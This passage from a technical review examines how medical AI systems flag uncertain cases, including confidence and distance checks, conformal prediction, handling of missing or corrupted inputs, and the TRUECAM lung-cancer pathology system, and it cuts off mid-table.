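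They then applied both checks in sequence, with cut-offs set on familiar images. The confidence check alone improved accuracy but removed few of the unfamiliar images. The distance check alone removed more of them, but the remaining answers could be less accurate than before. With both checks, the remaining answers were right more often and depended less on the artefacts than with either check alone. These results support the idea that the two checks catch different cases. However, using both also withheld more answers than either alone, and the experiment did not test a single check with a stricter cut-off that withheld equally many, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from combining them.

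Wagner and colleagues have since tested their detector on 12 detection tasks covering skin photographs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and tissue slides, and it outperformed existing detectors. It trains a small classifier to separate each new image from the training images, whereas most detectors make no direct use of the training data once a hospital is running the model.

### A 95% target at three sites

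A score that ranks cases well at a new hospital still needs a cut-off, which developers normally choose using data from the original hospital. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, tested such a cut-off without adjusting it for new data. They trained three networks on retinal photographs from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh and averaged the networks' probabilities for nine diagnoses. They chose the confidence cut-off that gave 95% accuracy on validation images from those hospitals, then applied it to new images from the same hospitals and to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD.

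| | Home | JSIEC | RFMiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstaining | 90.9% | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| Coverage at the fixed cut-off | 88% | 67% | 59% |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 94.7% | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Share of all errors withheld | 49% | 56% | 53% |

The first three rows come from the study, and the last is calculated from them. The system was less confident on outside images, abstaining on 41% of RFMiD images compared with 12% of internal ones. The cut-off caught about half of the errors on all three datasets. Accuracy fell because the system made nearly five times as many errors per image on RFMiD as on internal images, and about half of them still got through.

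A stricter cut-off would have been of limited use. To reach 90% accuracy, the system could have answered only 14% of cases on RFMiD and 52% on JSIEC, even if the researchers had chosen the cut-off using the correct answers. The 94.7% on the original dataset may also be optimistic, because that dataset has no patient identifiers and photographs of one patient could be in both the training and the test data.

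The decision threshold for glaucoma alone transferred even worse. The researchers used an improved system that added a network trained on the optic disc, where glaucoma damage is visible. They chose a threshold that correctly classified 90% of healthy eyes in their own data. On REFUGE, a dataset of images from other cameras, the same threshold correctly classified only 26% of healthy eyes, so 530 of the 720 would have triggered false alarms.

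The system could still rank eyes on REFUGE, where its AUROC was 0.885. With a threshold chosen on REFUGE itself, it could have cleared 90% of healthy eyes and detected 70% of those with glaucoma. A hospital with labelled photographs from its own cameras can therefore recover some of the loss by setting its own threshold. Sourav and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities using unlabelled images from the new sites, but this generally made the combined systems less accurate.

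### Confident and hesitant failures

Whether a confidence check can help also depends on how a model behaves when it fails completely. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) compared three types of network that outline liver tumours on CT scans. They trained all three on the same 103 patients, who had been treated for one type of liver cancer, and tested them on 133 patients from two outside collections, most of whom had untreated tumours.

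A model failed completely when its outline did not overlap the tumour at all. In these cases, the highest tumour probability anywhere in the scan averaged 41% to 46% for the convolutional and state-space networks and about 98% for the transformer. In one patient, the transformer outlined part of the spleen as tumour with a probability of 99.9% and missed a large tumour in the liver.

Part of this contrast follows from how the models failed. The convolutional network failed completely on 34 of the 118 patients in the larger collection. In 22 of them it outlined nothing, which means that no point reached 50%, so its highest probability had to be low. In the other 12 it outlined the wrong place, so it must have given at least one point more than 50%. The transformer never returned an empty outline.

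Referring the 30% of patients with the lowest confidence reduced the convolutional network's complete failures from 34 to 6. The 22 empty outlines were referred first because the researchers gave them a confidence of zero. The next 13 referrals included 6 of the 12 wrongly placed outlines. The 6 of 12 better shows what the confidence score adds, since software can detect an empty outline without one. The test included only patients with tumours. In a clinic where many patients have none, an empty outline is often correct, and referring every one would send all the patients the model had cleared to a radiologist.

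The researchers also tested whether a referral cut-off would transfer. They chose cut-offs that kept 70% of the 15 patients in the smaller collection and applied them to the larger one. The convolutional network kept 78% of patients and the state-space network 83%, and the quality of the accepted outlines improved with both. The transformer kept only 41%, so a radiology department using it that had planned to review 30% of its scans would have had to review 59%.

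The direction of miscalibration also changed. The convolutional and state-space networks were overconfident on the larger collection and mostly underconfident on the smaller one. A correction fitted to one outside hospital could therefore have made the probabilities worse at the other. The ECE would not have shown this change in direction, because it measures only the size of the gap.

Averaging the three networks' probability maps never did better than using the best single network, and all three tended to fail on the same patients, mainly those with small tumours. Patients with less than 5 mL of tumour made up 2% of the training data and 31% of the larger outside collection. The transformer's confidence when it failed may be specific to this experiment, since 103 patients is a small training set for such a network. Starting from a version pretrained on 5,050 scans did not reduce this confidence,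 but Kutlu and colleagues did not test longer training.

### Where the flags worked

The prostate study by Olsson and colleagues is the clearest case of a check that responded to unfamiliar tissue as it should. Their model checked biopsies for cancer, and conformal prediction labelled each one "benign", "cancer" or both. The researchers set the coverage target at 99.9% and referred every biopsy that received both labels. One test used ordinary biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. Another used rare tissue that is hard to diagnose, including unusual cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer.

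| | Ordinary biopsies | Rare tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
| Errors without conformal prediction | 14 | 44 |
| Biopsies referred | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Error rate among the answers given | 0.2% | 8.3% |

Conformal prediction referred 22% of ordinary biopsies and 80% of rare ones, where the model was least reliable. It removed about 41 of the 44 errors on rare biopsies, but much of that reduction came from the number of referrals, since referring 80% at random would have removed about 35. It was far more selective on ordinary biopsies, removing 13 of 14 errors where random referral would have removed 3.

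The model cleared none of the 108 benign biopsies that resembled cancer. It referred 106 to a pathologist and called the other two cancer, so it saved no work on these biopsies but avoided a wrong answer on nearly all of them. The error rate was 1.7% (3 of 179) instead of the promised 0.1%, but a hospital would probably accept that to avoid 41 mistakes.

The guarantee also failed when the scanner or the laboratory changed. On slides from a new scanner, the error rate exceeded every target the researchers tried. They could detect the change by comparing the distribution of predictions with that of the calibration set. This took 49 biopsies when only the scanner was new, and 10 or 12 when the laboratory was new as well. With such a test, a hospital can learn within days that the model needs recalibrating, but not which of those biopsies the model got wrong.

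*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested a Bayesian estimate of epistemic uncertainty on COVID-19 patients in Mexico. The researchers updated a neural network with each quarter's data and measured its uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout. For each training period, they flagged patients from other periods whose uncertainty exceeded the 95th percentile of the training data. These patients accounted for most of the errors. The model was consistently more accurate on the remaining patients, and its performance on them hardly changed over the course of the epidemic.

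How much this helps a hospital depends on how many patients exceed the cut-off. The cut-off is set to flag 5% of patients in the training period, but that share can grow as the disease changes. Catching most errors by flagging half of all patients would be far less useful than catching them by flagging one in ten.

Monte Carlo dropout was also among the methods that failed on withheld groups in *Trust Issues*, but Ulmer and colleagues tested whether uncertainty identified patients from a new group, while the Mexican study tested whether it identified wrong predictions. A score that mainly picks out ambiguous patients can be good at identifying wrong predictions but bad at identifying patients from a new group.

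## Experiments with missing, corrupted and manipulated inputs

Even when a patient and hospital resemble those in the training data, the patient's record can be faulty because a result is missing, a sensor has failed or somebody has altered a file. Researchers study these faults by damaging good records in a known way and measuring how the model responds.

### One missing laboratory value

Suppose that the sepsis patient's record is complete except for her lactate result, which has not arrived, and that the model calculates her log-odds of sepsis, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), as her lactate in mmol/L minus 6. The software fills the gap with 1.2, the average lactate of patients at the hospital. Her log-odds are then −4.8, which is a risk of 0.8%. Under the costs in the earlier example, the system clears everyone below 1%, so it clears her.

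But her low blood pressure and fast pulse make a high lactate more likely. Suppose lactates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are equally common among patients with similar signs. The corresponding risks are 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 27% and 73%.

| How the software fills the gap | Risk of sepsis | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital average (1.2) | 0.8% | Clear |
| Average for similar patients (3.6) | 8.3% | Refer |
| All five plausible values, with the risks averaged | 21% | Refer |

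The average for similar patients is a better guess, but it still gives too low a risk. Risk climbs steeply at high lactates, so high values raise the average risk more than low values lower it.

When a missing lactate result is replaced with the hospital average of 1.2, all three safeguards can fail to detect the problem. The model still makes a confident prediction, so the probability threshold does not stop it. Every member of an ensemble receives the same value, so the missing result does not make their predictions differ. An average value also adds little to the patient's distance from the training data, although an out-of-distribution detector might flag an unusual combination, such as very low blood pressure with a normal lactate.

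Statisticians call the last method in the table multiple imputation. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, gives the principle behind it, which is that uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information. If the software fills the gap *m* times, the total variance of the prediction is

$$T = \bar U + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) B$$

where *Ū* is the average variance of the prediction for a completed record and *B* is the variance between the completed records. Suppose that an ensemble's predictions for each completed record have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The five risks above have one of 31 points, so the total is about 34 points, and nearly all of it comes from the missing lactate. A single filled value sets *B* to zero. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* makes the same criticism of carrying forward a patient's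 previous result, a common practice in intensive care.

Values missing from real patient records can be just as hard to estimate. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* excluded the 761 patients without a systolic blood pressure reading because the missing values could be estimated only to within about 37 mmHg. Clinicians cannot exclude a patient who lacks a reading, but they can measure the patient's blood pressure.

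A completeness check does this by blocking the model from running until the essential values are present. It would have caught the missing lactate, but it also delays patients for whom the missing result would make no difference. If the woman's other signs had made her log-odds equal to her lactate minus 12, even a lactate of 7 would have put her risk at only 0.7%, and the system could have cleared her without waiting. Multiple imputation can distinguish cases where the missing value could change the decision from cases where it could not.

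A completeness check also depends on its list of essential values, because a record can pass a simple count of completed fields while missing the most important value. *Statistical and machine learning approaches for identifying biomarker associations in respiratory diseases* required at least 19 completed fields per record, then replaced any missing laboratory values with 0 without flagging the replacements to the model.

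### When a missing test is itself a clue

Another remedy is a missingness indicator, an extra input that records whether a value is present. It can help because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial score that predicts death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. More than 80% of the patients who stayed stable had no lactate result, compared with 7% of those who deteriorated.

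The score normally replaces a missing input with the patient's last result or, if there is none, with a normal value. The researchers compared this with two other methods.

| Values used for missing tests | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Normal values | 0.918 |
| Random values near the average for patients with the same outcome | 0.883 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.827 |

The second method used information that no hospital would have when making a prediction, which was whether each patient later deteriorated, but it still did worse than assuming that every missing result was normal. Sim and colleagues attribute this to untested patients being mostly well, which the more varied values obscured. The comparison also favours normal values because the score uses them by default, and several of the researchers work for the company behind the score.

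For the woman with suspected sepsis, though, substituting a normal value would be dangerous. Her doctor has ordered a lactate test, but until the result arrives, the software would treat her like a patient whose doctor saw no need for one. An indicator of whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests would distinguish the two patients. When Sim and colleagues added such an indicator, but no laboratory results, to a model that used only age and vital signs, the AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.849. However, the indicator depends on local testing habits and could mislead at a hospital that tests everyone on arrival.

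### Removing measurements and whole data types

These AUROC figures do not show whether the model's confidence falls when data are missing. Most research on missing data types does not show this either. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, reviewed methods for handling a missing scan or other input, including several for brain tumours and Alzheimer's disease, and found that their evaluations measured accuracy but not calibration.

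*EarlyDx* (2026) tested emergency diagnosis by a language model. Removing radiology reports lowered the F1 score for fractures by 0.37, and removing laboratory results lowered the score for acute kidney injury by 0.16. A missing input therefore matters for some diagnoses and hardly at all for others, but the test did not record whether the model became less confident about the affected diagnoses.

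Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, did track uncertainty. Their main model predicts cardiovascular death from up to 22 measurements, some of them taken from chest CT scans. For each missing measurement *j*, it uses an expected value and a variance *v<sub>j</sub>*. The variance that the gaps add to the log-odds is roughly

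$$V = \sum_j T_j^2\, v_j$$

where *T<sub>j</sub>* is the effect of measurement *j* on the log-odds. The model then averages the risk over this spread, much as multiple imputation does, but in 1 to 3 milliseconds per patient and without repeated sampling.

The researchers removed up to 60% of the measurements from records in a lung-screening trial and a study of heart disease. Among patients who later had an event, their model gave a falsely low risk to at most half as many as ordinary models did. In a simulation of clinics with no CT results, filling the gaps with population averages led to predictions of only 81 events for every 100 that occurred. Estimating the CT measurements from the rest of each patient's record raised this to 96.

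Lai and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide when a missing measurement was worth obtaining. In the screening trial, their system requested a reading of calcium in the heart's arteries only if the 90% range of a patient's risk crossed the 5% decision threshold. This required 55% fewer readings than requesting one for everyone at intermediate risk, and decisions were slightly better overall. They chose records for review by ranking patients by the uncertainty due to missing data alone, because the full range is widest near a risk of 50% even when the record is complete.

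These are the most encouraging results for carrying uncertainty into the prediction, but the researchers removed measurements at random or according to body mass index. In Sim and colleagues' hospital, tests were missing because doctors had judged the patients to be well. A method that treats these missing tests as random may overestimate those patients' risk.

The benefit was much smaller in Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*. Their model ignores missing inputs instead of filling them in. They point out that its softmax confidence can be similar for a complete record and one without the spinal-fluid results. They therefore increased each patient's predictive entropy according to the importance of the missing data types, and had the model abstain when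 the adjusted entropy exceeded a fixed cut-off.

| Rule | Records answered | Accuracy | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 882 | 86.2% | About 122 |
| Ordinary entropy | 774 | 89.3% | About 83 |
| Entropy raised for missing data | 756 | 90.0% | About 76 |

The adjustment referred 18 more records and caught about 7 more errors. That is a better yield than picking records at random, but a stricter cut-off on ordinary entropy might have done as well. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues suggest that the model's probabilities may already reflect some of the missing information. Spinal-fluid results were also the only data type missing from many records, which limited what the adjustment could add.

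They also removed everything except the thickness of one brain region. Most of the models they compared then gave every patient the same diagnosis, either Alzheimer's or healthy depending on the model. Only one, a linear model, gave probabilities close to 50%, so a probability threshold would have caught its predictions.

Conformal coverage that holds on average can also fail when an important measurement is missing, as Moayedikia's *Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns. The paper proposes calibrating each combination of available data types separately. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration patients per combination, so four data types, which form 15 combinations, need at least 285. Thirteen separate measurements form 8,191 combinations and would need more than 155,000. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) reduces this requirement by filling in missing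 values several times and reweighting the calibration cases. Its prediction ranges kept the coverage guarantee for each pattern of missing data and were much narrower than those of earlier methods.

Language models often answer when they should ask for more information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed key facts from medical questions and asked people whether the model should now abstain. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where people said it should. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models about facts that were absent from a patient's history. The models abstained in 88% to 99% of cases when given only the latest visit, but in 70% to 91% when given the full history, so the additional material made unsupported answers more likely.

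Telling a model to be more cautious does not solve this. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) included cases that could be decided despite missing information, like the patient whose lactate could not change the decision. Models that were better at recognising undecidable cases tended to do worse on these decidable cases, because they abstained needlessly.

### Corrupted values and noise

A wrong value can do more harm than a missing one, because it leaves no gap for the software to detect. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) tested this with models that predicted death in hospital, using the Boston intensive-care records later used in *Trust Issues*. They imitated faulty sensors and typing errors by multiplying one randomly chosen input by 10 or by 1,000 in every test record, repeating this for 30 inputs.

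Ensembles became more certain on average when the data were corrupted, so a cut-off on their uncertainty would have been worse than random at finding the corrupted records. Monte Carlo dropout also failed to detect them. The only reliable method was an autoencoder, which flags records it reconstructs poorly. Meijerink and colleagues explain the ensembles' behaviour with the example of a patient whose recorded temperature is 100 °C. A model that has learned that risk rises with temperature will confidently predict a very high risk for this patient. The same kind of extrapolation makes ReLU networks overconfident far from their training data.

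However, the autoencoder was not a good replacement for the other scores. When the researchers used it to abstain on uncorrupted records, the AUROC on the remaining patients fell slightly, probably because it rejected some extremely ill patients whose deaths were easy to predict. The experiment is one of the clearest arguments for using a detector alongside an uncertainty score.

A simple range check would also catch a temperature of 100 °C, but how the system handles the flagged value matters just as much. *A four-parameter laboratory risk stratification model at admission for 90-day mortality*, which covers patients with liver and kidney failure, marked implausible values as missing and then replaced missing values with the median. This is a common way to prepare research data, but in a live system it would turn an obvious error into an ordinary-looking result. A safer system would keep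 the flag and prompt staff to repeat the measurement.

*Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (Ahmed, Dera and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Bayesian uncertainty rises with noise in small images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and abdominal organs. The Bayesian network carries a mean and a variance through every layer, so a single pass gives both a diagnosis and its uncertainty. As noise increased, an ordinary network's softmax confidence stayed far above its accuracy, and on tissue images the gap grew from 13 to 80 percentage points. But the Bayesian network's variance rose with the noise and was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

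Abstaining above a variance cut-off raised accuracy by an average of 16% to 24% on the three datasets, but the network withheld just over half of its answers. Ahmed and colleagues had also chosen or trained the cut-offs using noisy images, which a hospital could not do for an unexpected fault. They also suggest treating a sudden rise in abstentions as a sign that something has gone wrong with the equipment or the model, which depends less on the exact cut-off.

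Newer tests have used more realistic damage than random noise. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied blur and changes in colour and brightness to the same collection of tissue images. A network that was right on 91% of clean images was right on only 40% with motion blur, 66% when the image was out of focus and 77% with altered colour saturation. A larger network was more accurate on clean images but hardly better with motion blur. These results show how many errors a safeguard would have to catch, but the study did not measure uncertainty, so it does not show whether any safeguard would catch them. Since blur did the most damage, a sharpness check like the one in *Fair-Eye Net* is a sensible first defence.

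### Manipulated inputs

Someone with access to an image file can also change it deliberately. Changes too small for a radiologist to notice can alter a network's diagnosis, its confidence or both. Softmax confidence, dropout variance and feature distances all come from the same network as the diagnosis, so one manipulation can distort all three at once.

When Ahmed and colleagues strongly manipulated tissue images in one experiment, their Bayesian network was right on 43% of images, while the ordinary network was right on fewer than 1%. However, the Bayesian network's average variance was higher for its right answers (0.65) than for its wrong ones (0.44), so a variance cut-off would have tended to withhold right answers and pass wrong ones. Under most of the manipulations they tried, though, the variance was higher for wrong answers.

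Some defences do not depend on the network. For example, if the scanner attaches a digital signature to each image, the hospital can detect any later change to the file. Developers can also train a network on manipulated images, but stronger manipulations often defeat this defence. Researchers have therefore looked for mathematical guarantees, most of which concern whether the diagnosis stays the same when an image is manipulated.

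Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, extend this approach to calibration. Their method works on a finished network without retraining. Developers sort labelled images into bins by confidence, as for the expected calibration error, and measure the gap in each bin. The method then gives an upper limit for that gap after any change up to a chosen size *R*:

$$\text{gap after the change} \;\le\; \text{measured gap} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L R$$

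The square-root term accounts for sampling error. In it, *m* is the number of images in the bin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 5%. *L* is the fastest rate at which confidence changes with the input among the images in the bin, so a change of size *R* can move the confidence by at most *LR*.

Suppose a bin has 200 images and a measured gap of 4 percentage points, *L* is 0.3 and *R* is 0.1. The sampling term is 9.6 points and the last term is 3, so the limit is about 17 points. If the altered images have an average confidence of 90%, at least 73% of the diagnoses should be right. With 2,000 images, the sampling term would fall to 3 points.

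The researchers tested the limits on 11 image collections with four networks and five kinds of altered input, 220 combinations in all. On familiar data, the actual gap stayed within the limit in 90% to 99% of bins. With two simpler methods, which use the calibration measured on altered images as the limit, it did so in fewer than half.

The method guarantees less than the word "certified" suggests. The limit applies to the average of a bin, so an individual patient's confidence can be badly wrong. It also excludes images whose confidence is close enough to the edge of a bin that the change could move them into the next one. The researchers estimate *L* from how fast confidence changes at each original image, but confidence can change faster a short distance away.

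A further difficulty is that the sampling term covers chance variation between groups of images, but not a fall in accuracy caused by the manipulation. If the original diagnosis keeps more than half of the probability, the network's answer cannot change, so accuracy cannot fall. In bins with lower confidence, the answer can change and accuracy can fall. Fillioux and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and that a network can remain well calibrated while misclassifying altered images.

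The limits are also too loose to support a rule such as clearing patients below a 1% risk. On familiar data, they differed from the actual gap by an average of 32 to 50 percentage points for the two smaller of the three transformer networks. The limits failed more often on three collections whose test images differed from the calibration images. For the one non-transformer network, they held in 23% to 57% of bins, depending on the kind of alteration. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, so a hospital would still need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs before relying on the limits.

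## Retrospective studies of complete layered systems

A retrospective study runs a system on stored cases that already have a diagnosis. If the system has several checks, its overall error rate does not show which of them reduced the errors. Researchers can find out by ablation, which means switching off one check, rerunning the same cases and comparing the results. If that check refers some patients instead of giving an answer, the comparison must also account for how many it refers, because almost any rule that refers more patients leaves fewer errors.

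Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, ran several such comparisons on TRUECAM, a set of checks added to models that read tissue slides. The models distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which need different treatment. *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system for the same task with a single check, an uncertainty threshold that separated high-confidence from low-confidence predictions. The high-confidence predictions were more accurate, even on slides from other institutions.

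### One slide through TRUECAM

A digital slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of square tiles and discards those without tissue. The main version of TRUECAM uses Inception-v3, an older image network, which the developers converted into a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. In a single pass, the model gives each tile a probability for each cancer type and an uncertainty that grows with the tile's distance from the training data.

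The first check combines the tile scores into one score for the patient. If that score passes a cut-off, the slide probably shows something other than these two cancers, and it goes to a pathologist.

The second part removes tiles instead of patients. Much of a slide can be normal tissue, inflammation or dead cells, yet in training every tile is labelled with the whole slide's diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their features. One cluster came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, another came mostly from squamous slides, and the third, which held two thirds of all tiles, was a mixture. They retrained the network without the mixed cluster, and the software ignores any tile from a new slide that falls into it.

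The system then averages the probabilities of the remaining tiles and applies conformal prediction. Suppose calibration has set the minimum probability for including a label at 12%. A patient with 93% for adenocarcinoma and 7% for squamous cell carcinoma gets only the adenocarcinoma label. A patient with 83% and 17% gets both labels, which TRUECAM treats as abstention.

With two classes, this last step is a probability threshold, here at 88% confidence. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using labelled cases, but it can withhold answers unnecessarily when the model is already accurate. TITAN, one of four larger pathology models in the study, was wrong on fewer than 5% of patients without any checks, so it already met the 95% target. With that target, conformal prediction still gave some patients an empty set, which meant they got no answer.

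### What each part of TRUECAM adds

The main dataset, TCGA, contains 941 patients with one slide each. Zhang and colleagues trained 20 models. For each model, they randomly split the 189 patients not used for training or validation into 100 for calibration and 89 for testing, and repeated this 500 times. The table gives average results per 89 patients. The two middle rows are calculated from the reported accuracies.

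| Version | Wrong answers | Patients withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 14 | 0 |
| With the Gaussian process | About 11 | 0 |
| With ambiguous tiles also removed | About 9 | 0 |
| With conformal prediction at a 95% target | Fewer than 4 | About 15 |

About half of the improvement came from better classification, before the system withheld any answers. The system then used conformal prediction to withhold answers for 15 patients, and these accounted for about 5 of the 9 remaining errors. Withholding answers for 15 patients picked at random would have caught one or two.

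Two controls make these results more convincing. When the researchers removed the same number of tiles at random, accuracy fell below that of the network that used every tile, so the choice of tiles mattered. They also applied conformal prediction to the original network and to a version with Monte Carlo dropout. Both gave similar numbers of correct, incorrect and withheld answers, which suggests that dropout added little to ordinary confidence. The Gaussian process gave more correct answers than either, with a similar number of incorrect ones.

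A 99% target reduced the error rate by 94% compared with the original network, but the version without tile removal gave a correct single answer for only about 32 of every 89 patients and withheld a single answer for nearly two thirds. Removing tiles did not increase the number of correct answers at this target. With 100 calibration patients, the cut-off for a 99% target is the highest of the 100 scores, so a single badly misjudged patient determines the cut-off for everyone.

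Of the single answers this version gave, 1.9% were wrong, although the target was 1%. That target applies to all prediction sets together, not to the single answers alone. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an extreme case. A system can reach 90% conformal coverage by giving 90% of patients both labels and the other 10% a single wrong one, so that every definite answer is wrong. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker recommend setting the confidence threshold with a different method, which guarantees the accuracy of the accepted answers with a stated probability.

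The gains were smaller for stronger models. UNI, a large network pretrained on many kinds of tissue, misclassified 6.9% of patients. The Gaussian process and tile removal together lowered that to about 6.2%, or roughly one fewer error among the 189 patients.

### Slides that show another cancer

Zhang and colleagues tested the first check with slides from 631 patients with cancers outside the lung, including 412 with bladder cancer, which can closely resemble some lung tumours. The full Inception version separated these slides from lung slides with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for the original network.

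The score that achieved this was 1 minus the average softmax confidence of the tiles, which did better on this network than the Gaussian process's uncertainty. The first check and the conformal step therefore use the same probabilities in slightly different ways. If the network assigns adenocarcinoma a probability of 60% in every tile, the average tile confidence and the patient's final confidence are both 60%, and both checks may flag the slide. If it assigns 95% to adenocarcinoma in half the tiles and 95% to squamous cell carcinoma in the other half, the average tile confidence is 95% but the final probabilities are 50% each, so only the conformal step flags the slide.

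When both checks average over the same tiles, a patient's final confidence is never higher than the average confidence of those tiles. The first check can therefore add to the conformal step's referrals only if it uses a stricter cut-off.

The Gaussian process's uncertainty differed more from averaged confidence in the larger models. For UNI, it detected foreign slides with an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.882 for averaged confidence. For CONCH, another large pathology model, the figures were 0.984 and 0.750. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models' richer features make distance from the training data more informative.

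At the cut-off that detected 99% of foreign slides, the Inception version also rejected 39% of the lung cancer patients. If 1% of slides were foreign, more than 97% of the flags at that cut-off would be false. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off using the foreign slides in the test, and warn that other kinds of foreign slide could go undetected.

### Whether the error guarantee survives

The conformal guarantee still holds after tiles are removed, provided the software applies the same fixed rule to calibration patients and new ones. It also holds when the detector rejects whole patients, if developers fix the cut-off in advance and calibrate only on patients who pass it. If they calibrate on everyone, the guarantee no longer covers the patients who remain. Suppose a 95% target leaves 50 misses among 1,000 patients and the detector rejects 200 of them. The miss rate among the remaining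 800 is 2.5% if the rejected patients include 30 of the misses, but 5.6% if they include only 5.

Foreign slides that pass the detector are a separate problem. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of lung and foreign patients and switched off the detector, conformal coverage fell from 95% to 47.8%. Neither lung label is right for bladder cancer, so each foreign patient counts as a miss even if the system returns both labels and refers the case. Coverage should therefore fall by about half, to 47.5%. The preprint interprets the drop to mean that 52% of patients got an incorrect subtype, but the coverage figure alone does not show how many foreign slides received a definite lung diagnosis.

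TRUECAM uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, to compensate for undetected foreign slides. It widens the prediction sets until coverage over all accepted patients, including those with foreign slides, reaches the target. If 3% of accepted patients have foreign slides, coverage among the lung patients has to rise to 97.9% to keep the average at 95%. The system achieves this by withholding answers for more lung patients, which does not correct the answers on foreign slides. If more than 5% of accepted patients have foreign slides, no adjustment can reach the 95% target.

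Coverage stayed close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures only when the detector and this adjustment were used together. But in these tests with UNI and CONCH, the detector rejected between 13% and 44% of lung patients, depending on the model and dataset.

To test a change of hospital, the researchers used CPTAC, a collection of 416 patients from another US research programme. They recalibrated TRUECAM on 100 of these patients, and it met its targets on the other 316. For the larger models, they trained a new classifier on each collection. These results support the guarantee when a hospital recalibrates the system on its own labelled patients, but they do not show that the original calibration works at a new hospital.

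Other evidence suggests that the conformal guarantee does not hold at new clinics. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumour tissue on slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others. The guarantee failed there until they recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new clinics. It also failed when they changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy images. For example, suppose coverage is 99% for adenocarcinoma and 91% for squamous cell carcinoma. Overall coverage is 95% when the two are equally common, as they nearly are in TCGA, but it would be 92.6% at a hospital where 80% of patients have squamous cell carcinoma.

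Zhang and colleagues also used the first check to reject CPTAC patients who looked unlike the training data, and accuracy on the rest improved. The Inception version's score is averaged confidence, so rejecting patients this way is close to ordinary selective prediction. The improvement does not show that the rejected slides came from unusual equipment or patients, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not identified what causes the shift.

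### Results by sex and race, and the Hong Kong cases

TRUECAM's developers measured fairness as the gap between the best and worst results among patient groups. With the Gaussian process and tile removal, the gap in accuracy between racial groups shrank by 38% on TCGA and 78% on CPTAC, compared with the original network. They then added conformal prediction with a 90% target and compared the average size of the prediction sets, which reflects how often the system withholds an answer. The gap in average set size between men and women shrank by 52% on TCGA and 73% on CPTAC, and the gap between racial groups shrank by 42% and 27%.

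The racial comparison on TCGA is weak. Its three groups are White, "Others" and "Not reported", and the third consists of patients whose race was not recorded. "Others" has 98 patients in the whole dataset and about 20 of the 189 in each evaluation, so one extra error changes that group's accuracy by 5 percentage points. Similar prediction set sizes also do not prove that the sets are equally reliable across groups. In a test on skin lesions by Mehrtens and colleagues, prediction sets met the overall target for how often they should contain the right answer, but fell short of it for melanoma and exceeded it for ordinary moles.

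The journal version of the TRUECAM study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. According to Vanderbilt Health, where some of the researchers work, this version added a sequence of real-world slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and tests on cancers of other organs. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the work, also mentions a task with 46 cancer classes. Neither announcement gives error rates, referral rates or the source of the thresholds for the Hong Kong cases, so it is unclear from them whether the guarantee held there without recalibration.

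Conformal prediction is more useful when there are many possible answers, as in the 46-class task. A set that narrows 46 cancers to 3 can help a pathologist choose the next test, whereas a set containing both lung cancers shows only that the prediction is uncertain.

### Learning when to defer

TRUECAM uses fixed rules to decide when to abstain. Liu and colleagues' 2022 system instead used a second network that learned from data when to refer patients. Its inputs were the 50 probabilities from the diagnostic networks and two entropy scores calculated from them. An adjustable weight in the training objective determined how readily it referred patients. The researchers compared this system with a single network that had an extra output for "refer". The table shows how many patients each had to refer to reach the same F1 score on the rest.

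| Diagnosis | F1 score | Second network with 50 models | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 38% | 55% |
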